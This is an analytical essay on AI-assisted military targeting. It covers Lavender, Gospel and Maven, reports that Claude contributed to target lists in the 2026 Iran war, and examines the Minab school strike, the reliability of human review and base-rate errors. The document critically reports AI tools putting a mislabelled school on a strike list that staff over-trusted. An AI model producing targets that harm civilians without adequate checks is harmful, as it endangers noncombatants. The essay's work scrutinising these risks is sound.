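A program like this learns from examples of militants, so someone must decide who counts as one. According to GZERO Media, a source who worked with Lavender's training team said some of the data came from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants. With them included, a high score would partly measure how much someone resembles a Hamas official. Officers must also choose a cut-off on the scale of 1 to 100, because no score marks the point where a civilian becomes a fighter.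 They can lower the cut-off if they want more names.

The Israeli military rejects this description. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. It said it has no artificial intelligence system that identifies such people or tries to predict who they are. More recently, it has added that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target.

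Part of this is compatible with what the officers said, because a score is not a confirmation and a database of scores would not be "a list of confirmed military operatives". But the denial that any system makes predictions directly contradicts them. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the Israeli tools it examined rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *Gaza*, a release on the same research, it said that Lavender and Gospel both use machine learning, but that it could not document when, where or how far the military relies on them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Two Israeli academics quoted there, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, defend the tools as "a very preliminary" part of the process, so much of the disagreement is about what people do afterwards.

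The officers' account is detailed and fits the commander's book, but only access to the system could settle whether it is right. In both versions, Lavender's data is about whether a person belongs to an armed group, and there is no mention of an estimate of how that person's death would affect the group.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim for Maven is that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. It comes from Probasco's study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In them, soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, remove the unlawful ones, set priorities, assign targets to firing units and fire. The exercises began with simulations and progressed to live rounds against practice targets. Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that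 handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff.

She does not say how anyone measured performance, and she left out operational details because the system was in use. The corps's commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. An army official quoted by MeriTalk said a digital targeting chain took 743 minutes to complete in the first exercise, in December 2020. The comparison is therefore probably about how fast a staff can process targets and how many people it needs.

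That would be a real reduction in staff, but the 2003 cell worked in a war, against people who were hiding, while the 20 worked in an exercise whose organisers knew the right answers. The 20 are also only the members of the cell. The count presumably excludes the people who labelled the images and the engineers at the companies, at least 21 of them, that took part in developing the system. Later versions of the claim are broader. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write of 20 people doing targeting work that had needed 2,000, without mentioning that the setting was an exercise.

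The comparison also doesn't show that either cell chose useful targets. Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting in 2003, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders, and Artificial Bureaucracy reports that none of the strikes killed the intended person. A staff of 20 could have processed the same strikes at a much lower cost and with the same result.

### "Would destroying it help?"

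*Digital Targeting* (King 2024) finds that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data for intelligence and targeting, and much less to make weapons autonomous. The three systems fit that pattern. They mostly identify and locate possible targets, though Maven also helps determine what could hit them. In 1943, by contrast, the Committee of Operations Analysts had to judge whether destroying a target would help to win the war. Defense One, borrowing a phrase from the journalist Shashank Joshi, finds no "causal mechanism" in the American use of Maven that links targets to the aims of the war.

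Klare (2026) suggests in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven does more. He writes that commanders can use Maven combined with Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and "rank them by strategic importance". He adds that the system can review damage reports after an attack and produce a new list within minutes. No other public account of a system in use in 2026 comes closer to claiming that software judges whether an attack would help.

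Klare does not explain where the measure of importance comes from. A commander might have ranked radar stations above depots, and the software would then apply that human judgement thousands of times. A language model might have written a plausible reason for each entry, much as Nash's colleagues wrote their 50 words. People could then check those reasons, whose quality would depend on the information the model had about Iran's stocks and spare capacity. Or the software might contain a model of Iran's forces and economy that predicts what they could still do after losing each target. Only such a model would calculate an answer to the committee's question, and no published description of Maven mentions one. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley of the Pentagon described the system's courses of action in terms of choosing the unit, the munitions and the direction of attack.

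This hardly matters for many military targets. An air force that plans to fly over Iran has an obvious reason to destroy its air defences, which made up 1,500 of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck, according to a White House count reported by Klare. But the count also includes 1,450 targets in Iran's "industrial base", which raise the problem of Schweinfurt again. Neither Klare nor CSIS mentions any estimate, by a person or a program, of how soon Iran could replace what those plants made.

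## What changes when targets are no longer scarce

American planners in 1943 could not have attacked 1,450 industrial targets in a few weeks, so they had to argue about which plants mattered most. Rostow thought this helped them. He wrote that the slow arrival of American bombers made the air staff give up, for a year and a half, any dream of a "Wagnerian cataclysm" that would bring Germany down. A serious attack on oil or transport would have meant hitting hundreds of targets, far more than the force could handle, so the planners set both aside and looked for a smaller set of targets.

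A shortage of bombers did not guarantee that planners chose targets well, or even carefully. The Americans chose ball bearings, and the RAF, also short of bombers in 1942, attacked whole cities. When bombers became plentiful in 1944, the Americans could attack oil, with far better results than they had against ball bearings at Schweinfurt. Scarcity did force planners to leave targets out, though, and others were likely to ask why they had omitted one such as electric power.

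Air forces used to be short of information as well as bombers. The Enemy Objectives Unit wrote about 16 aiming-point reports a month. At that rate, it would have needed 68 years to cover the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran. Nuclear weapons ended the shortage of striking power during the Cold War, and targeting software is now ending the shortage of located targets.

### Nuclear target lists

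Until about 1954 the United States had too few atomic bombs to spare any for minor targets. It then acquired hydrogen bombs, longer-range bombers and computers for planning attacks. McGinnis-Welsh writes in *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory* that each advance lengthened the target list, and the longer list required more weapons. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, produced its own estimates of Soviet strength and used them to seek funding. The historian David Alan Rosenberg (1983), in *The Origins of Overkill*, called this "bootstrapping".

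One of SAC's lists, from June 1956, is now public. The National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains declassified documents, counts more than 1,100 airfields and 1,200 cities on it, with 179 aim points in Moscow. The Moscow installations included a penicillin factory. SAC had stretched its top category, "air power", to cover government headquarters, atomic research centres and fuel stores. Every airfield had a priority number, but this only set the order of attack and did not exclude any airfield. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from about 2,400 weapons in 1955 to 22,229 in 1961.

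Planners could also use up more weapons without adding targets, by requiring a higher chance of destroying each one. Kaplan, in *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation*, reports that the 1960 war plan would have sent 3,423 weapons against 1,043 targets. The plan required an 80 per cent chance of destroying the less important targets and a 97 per cent chance for the seven most important. If each weapon has a 75 per cent chance of success and failures are independent, one weapon gives a 75 per cent chance of destroying a target, two give 94 per cent and three give 98 per cent. Raising the requirement from 75 to 97 per cent therefore triples the number of weapons needed.

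Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director from 1961 to 1963 of the joint staff that wrote the plan, thought SAC liked overkill because it "built up the prestige of SAC" and justified a larger budget (Burr 2007, *First Substantive Release of Early SIOP Histories*). Johnson came from the navy, which was competing for the same money, so his view of SAC's motives should be read with some caution.

The excess in the US nuclear war plan is well documented. In 1989 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked why the plan aimed 725 nuclear weapons at the Soviet transport network, and the general briefing him did not know. Cheney sent a civilian analyst, Franklin Miller, to find out. Miller's team found that the plan to destroy the Soviet tank army targeted the tanks, the factory that built them, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the ore plant that supplied the mill, and the mine. Some analysts at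 Strategic Air Command had already pointed out that a few warheads on the central links would be enough.

One of Miller's assistants asked a planning officer whether a smaller arsenal could still do the job. The officer replied that his staff did not analyse that and, under its rules, could not judge whether an attack would be militarily effective. The staff aimed all the weapons it had at all the targets on the list. The plan, in Kaplan's words, was "based on supply, not demand". Miller and the Joint Chiefs' officers then went through every weapon and target, and found that 5,888 weapons could serve the same aims as roughly 12,000.

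This is the clearest evidence that having plenty of weapons can weaken the choice of targets. SAC had people who could work out which links mattered, but it had a warhead for every link, so nobody needed their answer. The comparison with present wars has limits, because no one ever carried out the nuclear plan and so no one could correct it after a failure. An air force at war sees some of the results of its strikes, and it can run out of bombs.

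### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

The best-known figures for Israel's output of targets come from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he said the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but produced 100 new ones a day during the fighting of May 2021 and attacked half of them. Kochavi credited the Targeting Directorate, a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers who use AI, and did not mention Gospel. Common Dreams, drawing on +972 Magazine's investigation, attributes the same numbers to Gospel. The magazine's reporter told Democracy Now! (2023) that the military set up the unit in 2019 to produce targets faster.

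Taken literally, going from 50 a year to 100 a day is a 730-fold increase. Kochavi had made a much smaller claim in a speech covered in JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* (2022), saying that the unit now produced a year's worth of targets in "a month or two", depending on the arena, which is a six- to twelvefold increase. The two claims are compatible because the figure of 100 a day describes eleven days of fighting, when armed groups gave away their positions by firing rockets and moving about, while the old figure describes whole years, most of them fairly quiet. The 730-fold increase therefore combines the effect of software with the effects of war, hundreds of extra staff and perhaps a looser idea of what counts as a target. The six- to twelvefold increase is probably nearer to what the directorate added, though it also includes the effect of the extra staff.

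Kochavi also recalled a senior general telling him that "artificial intelligence doesn't win wars". After May 2021 he asked the general, "So, what were you saying?" But his evidence in the interview was a count of targets. In the 2022 speech he went further, claiming that recent operations had left Hamas "not even thinking of responding" to Israeli attacks. Eleven months later Hamas attacked southern Israel. Kochavi had learned very little about what Hamas intended from the high output of targets, though the attack does not prove that the military had picked the wrong targets in 2021.

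### Reviewing 1,000 targets a day

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the total was 5,500 by 11 March, or about 460 a day. The average over 38 days was about 340 a day. Planners had presumably listed many of the first day's targets before the war, since air bases and headquarters don't move. The first-day total therefore reflects how fast American forces could strike more than how fast Maven could find targets.

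The pace still matters for anyone who has to check the list. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours has about 86 seconds for each. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, does the same calculation for 500 targets a day and gets just under three minutes. He adds that the air force hopes eventually to hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each.

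These calculations assume a single reviewer, but a headquarters can employ more. The number of posts it must staff around the clock equals targets per day times minutes per review, divided by the 1,440 minutes in a day. The table rounds up to whole posts.

| Targets | Time for each, with one reviewer | Posts for a 20-minute review | Posts for a two-hour review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | 14 minutes | 2 | 9 |
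| 340 a day | 4 minutes | 5 | 29 |
| 500 a day | 3 minutes | 7 | 42 |
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 14 | 84 |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 334 | 2,000 |

Staffing fourteen posts in three eight-hour shifts takes 42 people a day, not counting cover for days off. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that more than 50,000 American service members were deployed for the campaign. A list of 1,000 targets a day therefore does not by itself force reviewers to decide on each target in 86 seconds, and if they have that little time, it is because somebody decided not to add more reviewers.

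Review is harder in practice than the table suggests. Targets arrive in bunches, some checks have to wait for a new satellite image, and few officers have the authority to approve a strike. The need for reviewers also reduces the savings that make the software attractive. The cell of 20 people, split into three shifts, has six or seven on duty at any time. Even if they did nothing but review targets, that is half the number needed to spend 20 minutes on each one at the first day's pace.

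Forty-two careful reviewers, each seeing about 24 targets in a shift, one file at a time, could confirm that every file described a real radar station or factory. But someone would have to read the whole list to judge whether the thousand targets together would achieve anything.

### Efficiency and efficacy

Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, thinks the American air force has let tempo replace strategy. He cites its 2025 doctrine note on AI, in which the air force promises faster and better intelligence but says little about how to fight. Air force generals and others in the Pentagon have told him they hope AI will finally make strategic bombing work. He expects such bombing to fail as it did in Korea and Vietnam, though he grants that it helped persuade Serbia to leave Kosovo in 1999. He would rather use AI for drones that support troops and ships, and for maintenance and supply.

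His history supports the view that bombing rarely wins a war by itself. It is weaker evidence against volume or software, because most of the campaigns in it used no targeting software and failed for various reasons.

Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, offer an account of how the substitution happens. They use the military historian Martin van Creveld's distinction between efficiency, which means getting the most out of time and labour, and efficacy, which means achieving a particular aim in war. A Swiss watch accurate to a fraction of a second is useless if its owner has set it three hours slow. Sensors record where an enemy is and what he does, but not why he fights, so a process built on sensor data leaves out his reasons. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde give the example of the Human Terrain Teams, which the United States sent to Iraq and Afghanistan to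 learn about local society. The teams' findings did not fit the targeting process, and the military went back to what it could count.

Barrett-Taylor and Wilde's further claim that efficiency and efficacy work against each other seems too strong. Finding a launcher faster does not make anyone worse at strategy, and the oil campaign of 1944 needed a large and efficient bomber force. The nuclear plan supports a more modest claim, that when adding a target requires almost no effort or resources, nobody has a reason to ask what it is for. Miller's review also suggests that the damage is reversible. He kept the computers and the war aims but made people justify each entry.

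### The case for speed

Commanders have a good case for speed when targets move. In the first of the army exercises that developed Maven, the targeting chain took 743 minutes. A missile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel nearly 500 kilometres in that time, so choosing the right target is not enough. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI tools can turn work that took hours or days "into seconds", while people still make the final decision. He was running the campaign and had reason to praise his tools, but the launcher example holds whether or not his claim is accurate.

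Finding a factory a few hours sooner gains very little, because it will still be there next month. Striking a whole industry at once could matter more. Germany recovered from the raids on Schweinfurt's bearing plants partly because it had four months between them. When an input is hard to replace, losing a third of it may do little harm, but losing nine tenths is catastrophic. An air force that could have hit every bearing plant within a week, and kept hitting them, might have come close to the larger loss. This is the best argument for volume, but it holds only if planners concentrate the strikes on one target system. If they spread 1,000 strikes over a dozen industries, each may lose a third of its capacity and carry on. Choosing between target systems therefore becomes more important when targets are plentiful.

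Software could also give planners time to make that choice. CSET's researchers argue that staffs could plan faster and with fewer people, while keeping human judgement, if software gathered the data now scattered across slides and spreadsheets. They say this might also shorten the 72-hour planning cycle. The officers freed from this work could compare several target systems, as the Enemy Objectives Unit did.

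That hope is reasonable, but CSET's two case studies are proposals, and no published account shows a headquarters using the saved time this way. In the Georgia Tech article, a former naval intelligence officer points out that some organisations squander advanced technology while others make up for its weaknesses. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) accepts that AI sped up the campaign but insists that analysts must know when to question the AI's recommendations.

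### What the war with Iran can show

Almost nine months after the first strikes, the war had no clear winner. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the first day's attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that his son now leads the country. Iran was still hitting American forces in the region and some of the few oil tankers that risked sailing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring success. Other former officials said the software had largely done what its makers programmed it to do.

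The war refutes the idea that striking enough targets fast enough will make an enemy give in within weeks. But it doesn't show that the targets were badly chosen, because nobody knows how a slower campaign against fewer targets would have gone. Iran might have done more damage if it had kept the missiles and ships it lost. A government can also fight on after losing most of its weapons, as Germany's did.

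Outsiders do not have a full statement of what the strikes were for. The Inspector General gives the broad aims as dismantling the regime's security apparatus, including its missile production and navy, and ensuring that Iran never gets nuclear weapons. But Nieberg and Slayton (2026) reported in September, in *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury*, that the operational goals are classified. The Pentagon says the operation finished on 5 May, according to LaPorta (2026), in *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*, although American operations against Iran continued. A critic who judges the campaign by November's stalemate is therefore measuring a different outcome, over a longer period, than an official who counts the ships sunk by May.

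Munitions are still scarce and expensive. By 29 June the Pentagon put the campaign's cost at $33.4 billion, of which $22.3 billion was for munitions, presumably including interceptors fired at Iranian missiles. Software can add another thousand targets to a list at very little cost, but it does not supply the bombs, so planners who will not shorten the list themselves will have to stop when the weapons run out.

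## Wrong entries on a target list

An air force with enough bombs for every entry on its list can still go wrong in three ways. It can miss. It can accurately hit a building that the list calls a barracks but that is actually a school. Or it can destroy a factory that the list described correctly, but the enemy carries on without it, as Germany did after the raids on Schweinfurt.

The wartime debate was mostly about bombs that missed and factories that did not matter. Crews who could find nothing smaller than a town at night had little reason to ask what a single building contained. Bombers sometimes attacked the wrong place, as on 1 April 1944, when American crews mistook the Swiss town of Schaffhausen for a German one and killed 40 people, but in that case the navigators made the error and the target list was correct. A modern guided missile usually lands within a few metres of its coordinates,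 so whoever supplies the coordinates decides which building it hits. Far more now depends on list accuracy, the share of entries that are correctly identified.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 other people. They worked properly and hit the building whose coordinates the planners had supplied.

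George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July. His agency had nominated the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency as a target. It had the right street address but did not know where on the street the building stood, so an officer estimated the position from house numbers on nearby streets and picked a building about 300 metres from the headquarters. The Chinese had moved their embassy into that building in 1996, but American maps and databases still showed it in another part of the city. Staffs checked the target against their records of places to avoid and found no embassy there. One intelligence officer doubted it was the right building and phoned colleagues about it, but nobody stopped the strike.

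China never accepted that the bombing was an accident, and Tenet was defending his own agency. If his account is right, people made this error and missed it in review, with no targeting software involved.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was American and used two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

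The Pentagon's findings are known only through leaks. In March the New York Times reported a preliminary conclusion that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress have said that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command then held on to it. In October, senior officials were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

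The reported number of deaths varies by source and date. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has compiled many of these counts.

| Source | Date | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | March | 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab county | April | 156, including 120 pupils and a fetus |
| UN communication, citing information received | July | at least 168 |
| Airwars | October | at least 157, including 123 children |
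| UN fact-finding mission | by October | 157, including 123 children |

The figure of 168 deaths is probably an early overcount. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that doctors could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies, and the prosecutor replaced 168 with 156 after further investigation. Airwars first counted at least 152 deaths and now lists 157 victims by name. The later counts, based on identified victims, differ by one death.

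The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by 2016. Reuters found that the school had been online for years, with dozens of photographs of its pupils, and that its painted walls were visible from space in 2018. The Guard's navy still used other buildings on the same block, as Just Security points out, so a record describing the whole site as military would have been partly true.

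The record may have been stale partly because the DIA had paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, according to The New York Times (2026). But an analyst had recorded changes at the site years before the strike, and the note was lost among systems that did not share information, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Three sources told CNN that commanders had also received repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) argued within two weeks that the attack could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake", and these later reports strengthen its case.

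### Maven's part in the Minab strike

In March, most accounts held that software was not to blame. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar view from former military officials, who thought that the base was probably on a list analysts had built up over decades and that people had overlooked the new wall and separate entrance. Albergotti thought software would have been less likely to make this mistake, because a closer comparison of images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

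By October, people involved in the Pentagon's review were giving Bloomberg a less favourable account. They said that military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff to cuts, never assessed the site.

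The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. People wrote the label and failed to correct it, the software added it to a list within minutes, and other people accepted the list. It is still unclear whether Maven made a difference, because President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, and a naval base that had been in the files for years might well have been on the first day's list without it.

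Nobody has said publicly what Maven's recommendation was based on, or whether anyone ran software on old and new images of the site. Reports conflict about the role of the language model Claude. The New York Times describes it as helping to identify points of interest without directly creating targets, while The Decoder cites earlier reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person also made the final decision in the Belgrade bombing.

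### Two checks that read the same record

Review failed in both cases for much the same reason: the checks were not independent. Suppose a headquarters checks each of 1,000 wrong entries twice, and each check misses 10 per cent of them. If the checks are independent, the first misses 100 entries and the second catches 90 of those, so 10 survive, or 1 per cent. But if both reviewers consult the same stale record, the second misses the same 100 entries, and 10 per cent survive.

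Most real checks fall somewhere in between. If p is the share of errors that each check misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for identical ones, then:

share missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each check misses 10 per cent of wrong entries (p = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (r = 0.5), the two together miss 5.5 per cent. The second check then catches half as many of the first check's misses as it would if the two were independent. When r is 1, a third or fourth reviewer using the same record adds nothing. In Belgrade, every database listed the embassy at its old address. The British experts who reviewed the American ball bearing plan in 1943 shared the Americans' belief about stocks, although they weren't relying on an outdated file.

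Software such as Maven can raise or lower r. It is meant to replace eight or nine separate systems with one, which leaves reviewers fewer independent records to check. If the only copy of a record is wrong, everyone sees the same mistake. At Minab, though, an analyst had apparently recorded the right information in another system, and a properly merged database might have shown that note to the person approving the strike. Lawfare describes AI as magnifying old sources of error and creating new ones, which is fair as long as the old errors include those caused by keeping records in separate systems.

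A second check is most useful when it uses a different kind of evidence from the first. An officer who looks up a site in a local business directory may find a school listed there even if every military database labels the site a barracks.

### What "90 per cent accurate" means

A program that classifies people can be wrong at a predictable rate, unlike a stale record, which is wrong about one place. The best-known such figure is for Lavender, a program that reportedly scored people in Gaza by their resemblance to known militants. Abraham's sources said intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of its results by hand and found it 90 per cent accurate at identifying links to Hamas.

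If the 90 per cent describes the people Lavender flagged, then about 3,700 of the 37,000 were flagged wrongly. If the sample had 300 names, for instance, sampling error means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. It could be higher still if the checkers counted civilian employees linked to Hamas as correct, or if officers later lowered the cut-off score and added less certain names.

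"Accuracy" can also describe how well a program sorts everyone it screens, but that figure may be a very poor guide to who is on the list. Suppose a program screens a population of 1,000,000, of whom 2 per cent are combatants. It flags 90 per cent of the combatants (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves out 97 per cent of the civilians (its specificity).

1. There are 20,000 combatants, and the program flags 18,000 of them.
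2. There are 980,000 civilians, and it wrongly flags 3 per cent of them, or 29,400.
3. The list therefore has 47,400 names, of which 18,000 are right. That is 38 per cent.

This program classifies nearly 97 per cent of the population correctly, yet most of the people on its list are civilians. A program that flagged nobody would classify 98 per cent correctly. The proportion of civilians on the list depends heavily on the base rate (the share of combatants among the people screened), as the table shows for the same program.

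| Combatants among those screened | Combatants flagged, per million screened | Civilians flagged, per million screened | Share of the list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 29,850 | 13% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 29,400 | 38% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 27,000 | 77% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 15,000 | 97% |

Finding more of the combatants barely improves the list's accuracy. At a base rate of 2 per cent, even if the program found every combatant, only 40 per cent of the people on its list would be combatants. To raise that share to 90 per cent at the original sensitivity, the program would have to leave 99.8 per cent of civilians off the list.

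Gaza had some 2.2 million people. If Lavender really scored nearly all of them and wrongly flagged only 3,700, its mistakes affected fewer than one civilian in 500. That would be a remarkably low error rate for a program working from signs such as shared chat groups and changes of phone. Perhaps analysts had narrowed the pool of people beforehand, or the checkers used a generous definition of a correct result. The published accounts do not show which.

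A program's confidence rating is no substitute for a measured error rate. Air Force Times describes a target-recognition system from 2021 that was right about 25 per cent of the time but rated its confidence at 90 per cent. It also cites older figures for Maven, which identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Developers have had years to improve the detectors since then, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate the version used over Iran was.

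### Somalia before and after Maven

A detector can also identify an object correctly while people misjudge who is in it. In October 2019, while American special forces were raiding Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat, who said he was a farm labourer on his way home, lost an arm, and two of his friends died. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

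One case cannot show whether the software made such attacks more or less common. Shabibi therefore looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) describes the comparison, which The Intercept and Airwars published together in November 2026. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven, compared with 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

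The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that were harmful rose from one in seven to one in five, but with only about nine harmful strikes before and a little over thirty after, chance could explain the difference.

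The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who then headed American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the amount of proof needed to attack someone had "changed dramatically". Looser rules alone would probably lead to more strikes and more harm per strike. They took effect nine months before Maven arrived, so the strict rules covered part of the period before Maven and none of the period after it.

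A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the military keeps the information classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from the cases available. The figures do not show that Maven caused more civilian deaths or support the claim that it reduced them.

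### Using software to look for civilians

There is still a good case that software could reduce civilian harm. A staff that has to check 1,000 old entries before a war will probably look hardest at the ones that seem doubtful, but a program can search for signs of civilians around all of them.

*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a Palantir tool that searches for schools, hospitals and housing within a chosen distance of a proposed target. It always checks the American military's global no-strike list, which can be out of date, and users can add phone location data, social media posts and reports from aid organisations. The tool's value lies in these extra sources, because they do not depend on the military's own records. Lauren Spink of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict thinks AI could help armed forces protect civilians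 better, but she sees a tension between its speed and the time needed to understand who lives around a target.

David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, welcomes such tools but doubts that they would suit a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day and senior commanders in deep bunkers far from civilians. The Minab strike is evidence against his view. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that American forces struck 1,000 targets that day and that the school stood less than 100 yards from the naval base. A large war uses more old entries at once, so it probably needs such checks more than a small war does.

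The only evidence for the tool so far comes from demonstrations, and the magazine reports no measurement of how many wrong entries the tool catches. The tool's performance would also depend heavily on its settings, since users choose the search distance, the extra sources and the number of checks. A staff in a hurry could consult only the no-strike list, and in 1999 a check of that kind failed to find the Chinese embassy.

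## What human reviewers add to a list they did not make

A program can check whether a known hospital is near a target, but the people who compiled target files by hand contributed much more than that, often without being asked. When software compiles the file, the responsible officer may first see it when it is ready to approve.

### What the author of a target file knew

Every entry in the American air force's Bombing Encyclopedia needed about 50 words on why the target mattered. The reason might be thin or wrong, but a sceptic could ask Henry Nash, or whichever colleague had written it, what he meant. An officer who approves a software-generated entry can also write a reason, but it will be a reason for agreeing with an existing entry. Asking the software why it chose the target may not help. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and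 Rebera, 2026) calls many AI systems opaque because neither users nor developers can trace how an input led to an output. A language model can write a fluent justification for an entry, but the justification may not describe the calculation that produced the entry.

Planners who drew up their own target lists knew what they had left out. The Enemy Objectives Unit's draft plan against oil covered ten other target systems that the unit had considered and passed over. A reviewer who receives only a finished AI-generated list cannot tell whether the software gave a better target a low score or had no data on it. The software's developers may not know either. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), a study of one of the first trials of Israel's Gospel system, in 2021, found that it had plenty of examples of targets but lacked data on things that analysts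 had examined and decided were not targets. A program needs such cases to learn, for example, how an ordinary warehouse differs from a weapons store.

A reviewer can still supply political judgement, given the chance. In the spring of 1945 an American committee put Kyoto on its short list of targets for the atomic bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had not drawn up the list, but he struck Kyoto off and kept the city off when the general in charge of the bomb project pressed to put it back. Stimson cared about Kyoto's place in Japanese culture and feared that destroying it would turn Japan against the United States after the war.

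Wood and Rebera argue that judgement of this kind cannot be written down as rules, since programmers would otherwise have built it into the software. This argument is less convincing for language models, which learn a great deal that nobody wrote down as a rule. But they also describe judgement as a finite resource, which seems right. Stimson had weeks to think about a handful of cities, and the rank to overrule a general. An officer who has to clear hundreds of entries in a day has none of these advantages.

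Doubts about a target can be lost when a list is passed on. The intelligence officer who phoned colleagues about the building in Belgrade in 1999 had misgivings that no form required him to record. A program can express doubt as a score, but the score does not show which fact is uncertain. If someone sets a cut-off at 80, a name that scored 81 goes on the same list as one that scored 99.

An officer has to approve each strike, so someone can always be held responsible. However, that officer now answers for failing to object to the target rather than for choosing it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. If headquarters assign blame the same way, an officer risks less career damage by letting a bad entry through than by nominating it.

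### Experiments with the public and with cadets

People can accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which psychologists call automation bias, or ignore good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

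Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

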